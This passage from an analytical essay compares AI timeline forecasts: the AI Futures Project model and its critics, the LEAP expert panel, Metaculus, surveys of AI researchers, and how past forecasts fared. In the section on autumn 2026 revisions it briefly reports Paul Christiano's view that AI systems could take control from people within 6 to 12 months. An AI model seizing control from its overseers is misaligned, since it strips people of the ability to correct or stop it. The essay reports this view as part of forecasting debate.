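The earliest date, February, deserves the least trust because it comes from unusual simulations in a model that had just made a large error. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in August, the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November. When the authors also required the simulations to match their estimate for May 2026, a speed-up of 1.2, the dates moved later. They examined why the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

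Press coverage went further than the update. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published on a government technology news site, Croxton (2026) wrote that superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. The project's main forecasts for that year concern the Superhuman AI Researcher and TED-AI, which both fall short of its definition of superintelligence. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, also calls both of these superintelligence. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline.

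### Objections to the speed-up

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) had largely endorsed METR's findings before changing his mind about what they imply. He argues that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. A company whose researchers became more productive would want to give them more chips. In one model he cites, experimental computing power at twice its trend makes progress 1.24 times as fast, without any extra help from AI.

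The project can partly answer this, because its straight-line extrapolation of research taste assumes no further acceleration from automation and still gives 2027. That extrapolation could be right whatever caused the recent pace, but only if the pace continues, and a company cannot indefinitely increase the share of its chips that it uses for experiments.

Tadepalli also doubts the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff report. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. OpenAI put a similar choice to its researchers. By their estimates, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

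His question about what people would sacrifice is better than asking for a multiple, which encourages people to think of when they were most productive. But the OpenAI figure probably understates AI's total contribution, because it compares new models with GPT-5.2, which already helped researchers. It also comes from a different company.

The futurist Ramez Naam raises a different objection, about the tasks METR tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a delay of 22 months at one doubling every 131 days. The delay would be longer if time horizons on real work also grew more slowly, as Naam found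 at OpenAI between June and October. This weakens forecasts that rely on the time horizon more than it weakens the August model, which gives uplift more weight.

### From automated coding to governing

Tadepalli's most important objection for governments is that METR studied only AI research. Its report has no evidence on whether an AI that is excellent at AI research would soon match top experts in everything else. For this step, the AI Futures Model estimates how much further AI must improve after it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher, but none of its three methods uses data from a ministry, a court or a negotiation.

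Even the evidence on research taste is mixed. The project drew on early results from P-Zero Research's test of experiment design, but models did much worse at choosing between whole research proposals, a task closer to a minister's work.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, changed the model to allow for such a difference. This version splits research taste in two. One part is predicting whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a large one, which a company can check and AI can practise. The other is judging whether the measured result leads to anything useful in the real world, and here the author assumes that AI improves by only 0.5 standard deviations a year instead of three. TED-AI then arrives in February 2029. If both parts improve at the faster rate, it arrives in June 2027, close to the project's own result.

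The figure of 0.5 is also a guess, and the change delays TED-AI by only 20 months. But the delay could be much longer for governing. An AI company can run thousands of experiments in a month, while a finance ministry produces one budget a year and may wait several more years to see its effects. ronbodkin cites Tom Reed's argument that, in most fields other than coding, the data needed for superintelligence will become available only once people use AI throughout the economy. If that is right, AI would have to help govern for some time before it could learn to govern well.

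Some evidence points against this. GPT-5 applied the law correctly in every run of Posner and Saran's accident case, although no country had used it as a judge, and AI systems became good at forecasting elections without having administered any. Skill can clearly carry over from text and from training in other fields. But researchers could check the answers in law and election forecasting, which they cannot do for a decision to sign a treaty.

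By definition, a TED-AI would give a foreign minister advice as good as a top diplomat's. But a ministry can already consult several top diplomats, have them criticise one another and still make a bad decision because the cabinet ignores them. The project's model does not cover when governments will adopt such an AI or how often ministers will follow its advice, and the project would need to estimate both to forecast when AI will improve such decisions.

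## Expert panels and surveys: what forecasters say about the date

The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to do AI research without human help in 2027. Larger groups of forecasters give dates from 2027 to the next century. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about AI, but a lot of it comes from forecasters answering questions about different events, or differently worded questions about the same event.

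### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs ForecastBench, has surveyed the same group of specialists, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), about once a month. The surveys will continue until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that the institute wants to know what experts and the public believe about AI, and why.

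*Introducing LEAP* lists 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. Twenty of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Not everyone answers every survey, and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) has answers from 277 of the experts.

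In the first three surveys, forecasts barely differed between professions, including economists and AI company staff. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The mix of professions therefore has little effect on the panel's medians. The panel's members could still differ from specialists who had no interest in joining.

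LEAP will settle some of its questions with published figures, such as the share of American ride-hailing trips in driverless cars. Others, including whether AGI exists, have no agreed measure. The panellists will vote on those, so each forecaster has to predict the vote.

### A median date of 2050

The panel gave its latest AGI forecasts in a survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

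These dates leave out the one-in-five chance that the vote happens after 2100 or never. When that chance is included, the probability of AGI is about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 50% by 2057 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

To count as AGI, an AI system has to be commercially available and meet two conditions:

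- In "every primarily non-physical occupation", across all sectors, it can outperform an employee at the 90th percentile, going by human performance in 2025. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote to the published results describes a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The full definition requires less, so readers who see only the footnote will picture a system that is too capable.

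The definition covers ministers and judges because it includes every non-physical occupation. But it has no test of governing, so the panellists would have to decide for themselves whether an AI had outperformed a foreign minister. It also lets an AI fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job, which for a foreign minister could include deciding whether to sign a treaty. The definition does not require a lead of orders of magnitude either, since an AI could qualify by being slightly better than the 90th percentile and several times as expensive.

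The institute also asked a question closer to judgement, about how AI would affect Americans' own ability to make difficult decisions over the next 20 years. Among the experts, 58% expected that ability to improve, compared with 37% of the public. Another 39% of the public expected it to get worse.

The published results of the next two surveys contain no new date for AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers May and June, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed, the American government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count as such a restriction because both models had already been released, but it came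 much sooner than most panellists would have expected such a step.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports what experts expect to happen to the economy if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. In that case, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, up from about 2% in recent decades, and gives only a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. Most of the panel seems to think that factors other than AI's capabilities would limit how fast it changed the world.

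### The panel's forecasts for time horizons

In the same survey, the institute asked how long METR's highest 80% time horizon, then about 1.5 hours, would be at the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. METR published its measurement of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview three days before the survey closed.

The panel also forecast when the horizon would reach eight hours, with medians of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Together, the experts' two medians imply growth from 3.4 to 8 hours in about four years, or one doubling roughly every three years. The horizon had doubled every 196 days on average since 2019. At that rate, it would grow from 3.1 hours in May 2026 to eight hours by the end of January 2027. At METR's faster trend of one doubling every 131 days, it would reach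 eight hours by early November 2026.

The experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on computing power. They may also have doubted that METR could keep measuring such long tasks, which has since become a problem. But an immediate sixfold slowdown is a strong prediction, and probably few of them meant to make it. People often underestimate exponential growth when they guess a date without calculating it.

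The panel as a whole has changed its views slowly. In 2025 the institute asked members to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by Nate Silver, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, and it asked them again nine months later. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of those who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer.

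### A 23% that was not a probability

LEAP's first report, in November 2025, included three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer. In the "slow" one, it is a useful assistant. The report originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

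The experts had instead estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in 2030, pick each scenario as the closest match to reality. A share of votes is not a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

The difference can be large, as the blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows with an example that a small change makes easier to follow. Suppose a panellist sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, 90% of the panel will recognise it, and if it doesn't, 20% will wrongly choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share of votes is

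0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the panellist's best answer is 36%, even though they believe the chance of rapid progress is 23%. On the same assumptions, a panellist who answered 23% would believe the chance was only about 4%.

Few people would do this calculation in the middle of a long survey. One superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, admitted he had misread the question, and others probably did too, so we can't tell what the average of 23% means. It could be close to a true probability if most people made the same mistake.

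The institute corrected the wording, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, defended asking about the panel's vote by saying that the institute can score the result, whereas people in 2030 may still argue about which scenario came true. He also said that the report's main findings rest on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agrees that the error does not invalidate them. titotal suggests also asking people directly what they believe, even if nobody can score the answer.

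The AGI question of 2026 does ask for a probability, so it avoids this confusion, but it still combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about the panel. Someone who is certain that AGI will arrive, but expects colleagues to keep denying it, should give a late date. LEAP is also due to end in 2028, so for most of the period the question covers, there may be no panel to vote.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the reporting error, also complained that panellists who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no option to choose. That scenario has household robots making coffee and unloading dishwashers in some homes by 2030, while forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. Reading the scenarios may also have made fast progress seem normal. Bouchard put the chance of reaching the slow scenario's capabilities by 2030 at well under one in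 a thousand. That estimate now looks too low for software, since AI can already do much of what the scenario describes. Bouchard's general concern about wording is sound, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing and anchoring among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

### AI researchers in 2023

An older and larger survey shows most clearly how much wording affects forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports predictions collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Others estimated the same for every occupation, and their combined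 forecast reached 50% in 2116.

The two dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The second group first thought about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. That probably made them think of obstacles that the abstract phrase "every task" does not bring to mind.

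A smaller change to the question also had a large effect. Half of the researchers gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines that can do every task, and their average answer was 2040, or 17 years ahead. The other half gave the chance of such machines by fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, and their answers implied a 50% chance by 2057, or 34 years ahead.

Both definitions excluded parts of a job where being human is an advantage in itself, "e.g. being accepted as a jury member". Much of a minister's authority is of this kind, because it comes from an election or an appointment. The researchers' dates are estimates of when machines could do the work and don't cover whether anyone would accept a machine in the role.

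The survey also covered the claim about orders of magnitude, at least for technology. Researchers considered an argument that once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median researcher rated this about as likely as not. Researchers were much less inclined to expect an immediate leap in ability. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be "vastly better" than humans at all professions two years after machines could do every task, and a 60% chance after 30 years, which would be 2077 if machines reach that point in 2047.

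Researchers' expectations have changed a lot since the surveys began, though not always in the same direction. In 2016, they gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys. But for 15 of the 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, the 2023 dates were later than the original ones. In the latest round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2024), researchers again expected advanced AI sooner than before.

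### Metaculus and the converts of autumn 2026

Metaculus lets anyone predict when the first general AI system will be announced, and forecasters can revise their answers at any time, so its estimate moves faster than a survey's. On 26 February 2026, the estimate for its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* was April 2033. By late July, it had moved 29 months earlier, to November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036, based on about 1,900 forecasters.

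According to Longterm Wiki, the system must pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and score highly on MMLU, a benchmark of academic questions, and APPS, a benchmark of programming problems. It must also have robotic abilities. A system that met all these conditions might still not know how to run a ministry, and it would fail if it could not control a robot, even if it gave a president excellent advice. The estimate for a similar Metaculus question, about a "weakly general" system, was September 2027.

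After METR's November report on Anthropic, several well-known people gave earlier dates, which Mowshowitz collected. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take control from people within 6 to 12 months, and wants companies to pause until they have much better ways to align and secure their models. Without a deliberate slowdown, Mowshowitz himself would be surprised if nothing close to a fully automated AI researcher existed by the end of 2028.

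Christiano's statement is about a danger that might arise, while Patel's is about when a technology will exist. Mowshowitz warns that people who discuss "timelines" may mean when a capability arrives, when it affects the physical world, or when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. He also thinks many of the revised dates are overdue, because the companies had been describing the faster pace for months before METR confirmed it.

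Examples of people who changed their minds give little indication of how many others did not. LEAP surveys the same panel repeatedly, so it could measure this, but its AGI question closed six months before METR's report.

### The same event in different words

By some definitions, AGI has already arrived. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* (2026), from the consulting firm Forrester, says that GPT-6 Astra meets the first of Forrester's four stages of AGI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, reserves the term for a system with all human cognitive abilities. In August 2025 he expected one in 5 to 10 years, possibly nearer to 5. Unless the table states otherwise, survey dates are when the forecast probability reaches 50%.

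| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester, 2026 | AI reaches the first of four stages | Already |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can do AI research without people | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | September 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including robotic abilities | November 2030 |
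| Demis Hassabis, August 2025 | AI has all human cognitive abilities | 2030 to 2035 |
| AI researchers, 2023, asked for a year | Machines can do every task | 2040 |
| AI researchers, 2023, asked for a chance | Machines can do every task | 2057 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Panel agrees AGI exists, if it does so before 2100 | 2047 |
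| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Panel agrees AGI exists, if it does so before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | The same, with the chance that it never happens | About 2057 |

LEAP's experts and superforecasters answered the same question, and their dates differ by three years. The researchers surveyed in 2023 came from a single population, but a change in the question's wording moved their date by 69 years. In these surveys the definition affected the date more than the choice of respondents did, so a date quoted without its definition leaves out the most important information.

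Differences in wording do not fully explain the gap between forecasts. The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. This standard is harder to meet than LEAP's 90th percentile, so the date should be later, but it is more than 20 years earlier than the LEAP experts' median. LEAP's conditions about price and a majority vote might account for a few of those years. The rest comes from a real disagreement, mostly about whether AI that automates AI research will quickly become good at everything else.

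### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have a poor record on AI capability, and nearly all their errors are underestimates. In December 2025 the median LEAP expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a very hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached the 33% forecast for 2030 shortly after the survey closed, although the test was small and 33% meant solving 5 of 15 problems.

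In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares several groups' forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Todd, a LEAP panellist, includes his own mistakes.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
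| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers in 2024: about 2054 | Solution published in September 2026 |

The last error is the most striking. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward, about 28 years before the researchers' median date. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

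He blames two habits for his errors. In early 2025 he was unsure whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected benchmark scores to rise by a constant number of percentage points, although going from 10% to 20% can take no more progress than going from 2% to 4%.

By his scoring, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who expected their 6-month promises to take 6 to 18 months would have done well. This counts in favour of Altman and Amodei, whose forecasts many people dismiss as advertising. But the scoring covers only 18 months, and no one can yet check the leaders' forecasts about superintelligence.

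Most of the forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

### The 2022 tournament

The longest record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who forecast near-term and distant events and tried to persuade one another about threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% and the median expert at 6%, and the two groups' views moved little closer after months of argument.

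By September 2025 the institute could score the short-term questions. Both groups had underestimated AI's performance on three benchmarks, covering competition mathematics, academic knowledge and reading long texts. Their forecasts were worse for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The Brier scores for those forecasts are about 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible.

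The institute found that people who did well on the questions for 2025 were no more or less worried about the rest of the century than people who did badly. Accuracy on those questions therefore doesn't help us decide which long-term view to trust.

The tournament showed only that picking the best short-term forecasters would not have changed the long-term estimate. It did not show that short-term accuracy is unrelated to long-term accuracy, which nobody can measure until the dates arrive. A person who forecasts well over three years may well do so over thirty. Picking the best short-term forecasters may not change the estimates for AGI dates either. LEAP plans to identify its most accurate members as questions resolve, and they could be as divided about 2050 as everybody else.

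### How far to correct the dates

Forecasters have often underestimated the pace of AI progress. If progress runs at twice the pace LEAP's experts expected, the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 become 12, and their median moves to 2038. Some adjustment towards earlier dates seems justified for software, mathematics and other subjects that benchmarks cover. The case is weaker for the economy and for government, where the same forecasters have made no comparable error.

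A simple correction is also unreliable because LEAP's definition requires AI to succeed in every non-physical occupation. If AI passed the standard in 99 occupations out of 100 by 2030 and in the last one in 2050, AGI would arrive in 2050, and faster progress in the other 99 would not change that date. Panellists can therefore expect very rapid progress in programming and still give a late date.

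Read literally, the definition requires an AI to outperform nine in ten ministers, judges and diplomats at most of their work. The forecast date is therefore the latest date by which AI would reach that level in these jobs, and it might do so in some of them decades earlier. LEAP has published no separate dates for these occupations. Before asking its panellists for a date for foreign ministers, the institute would have to tell them how to identify a minister at the 90th percentile.
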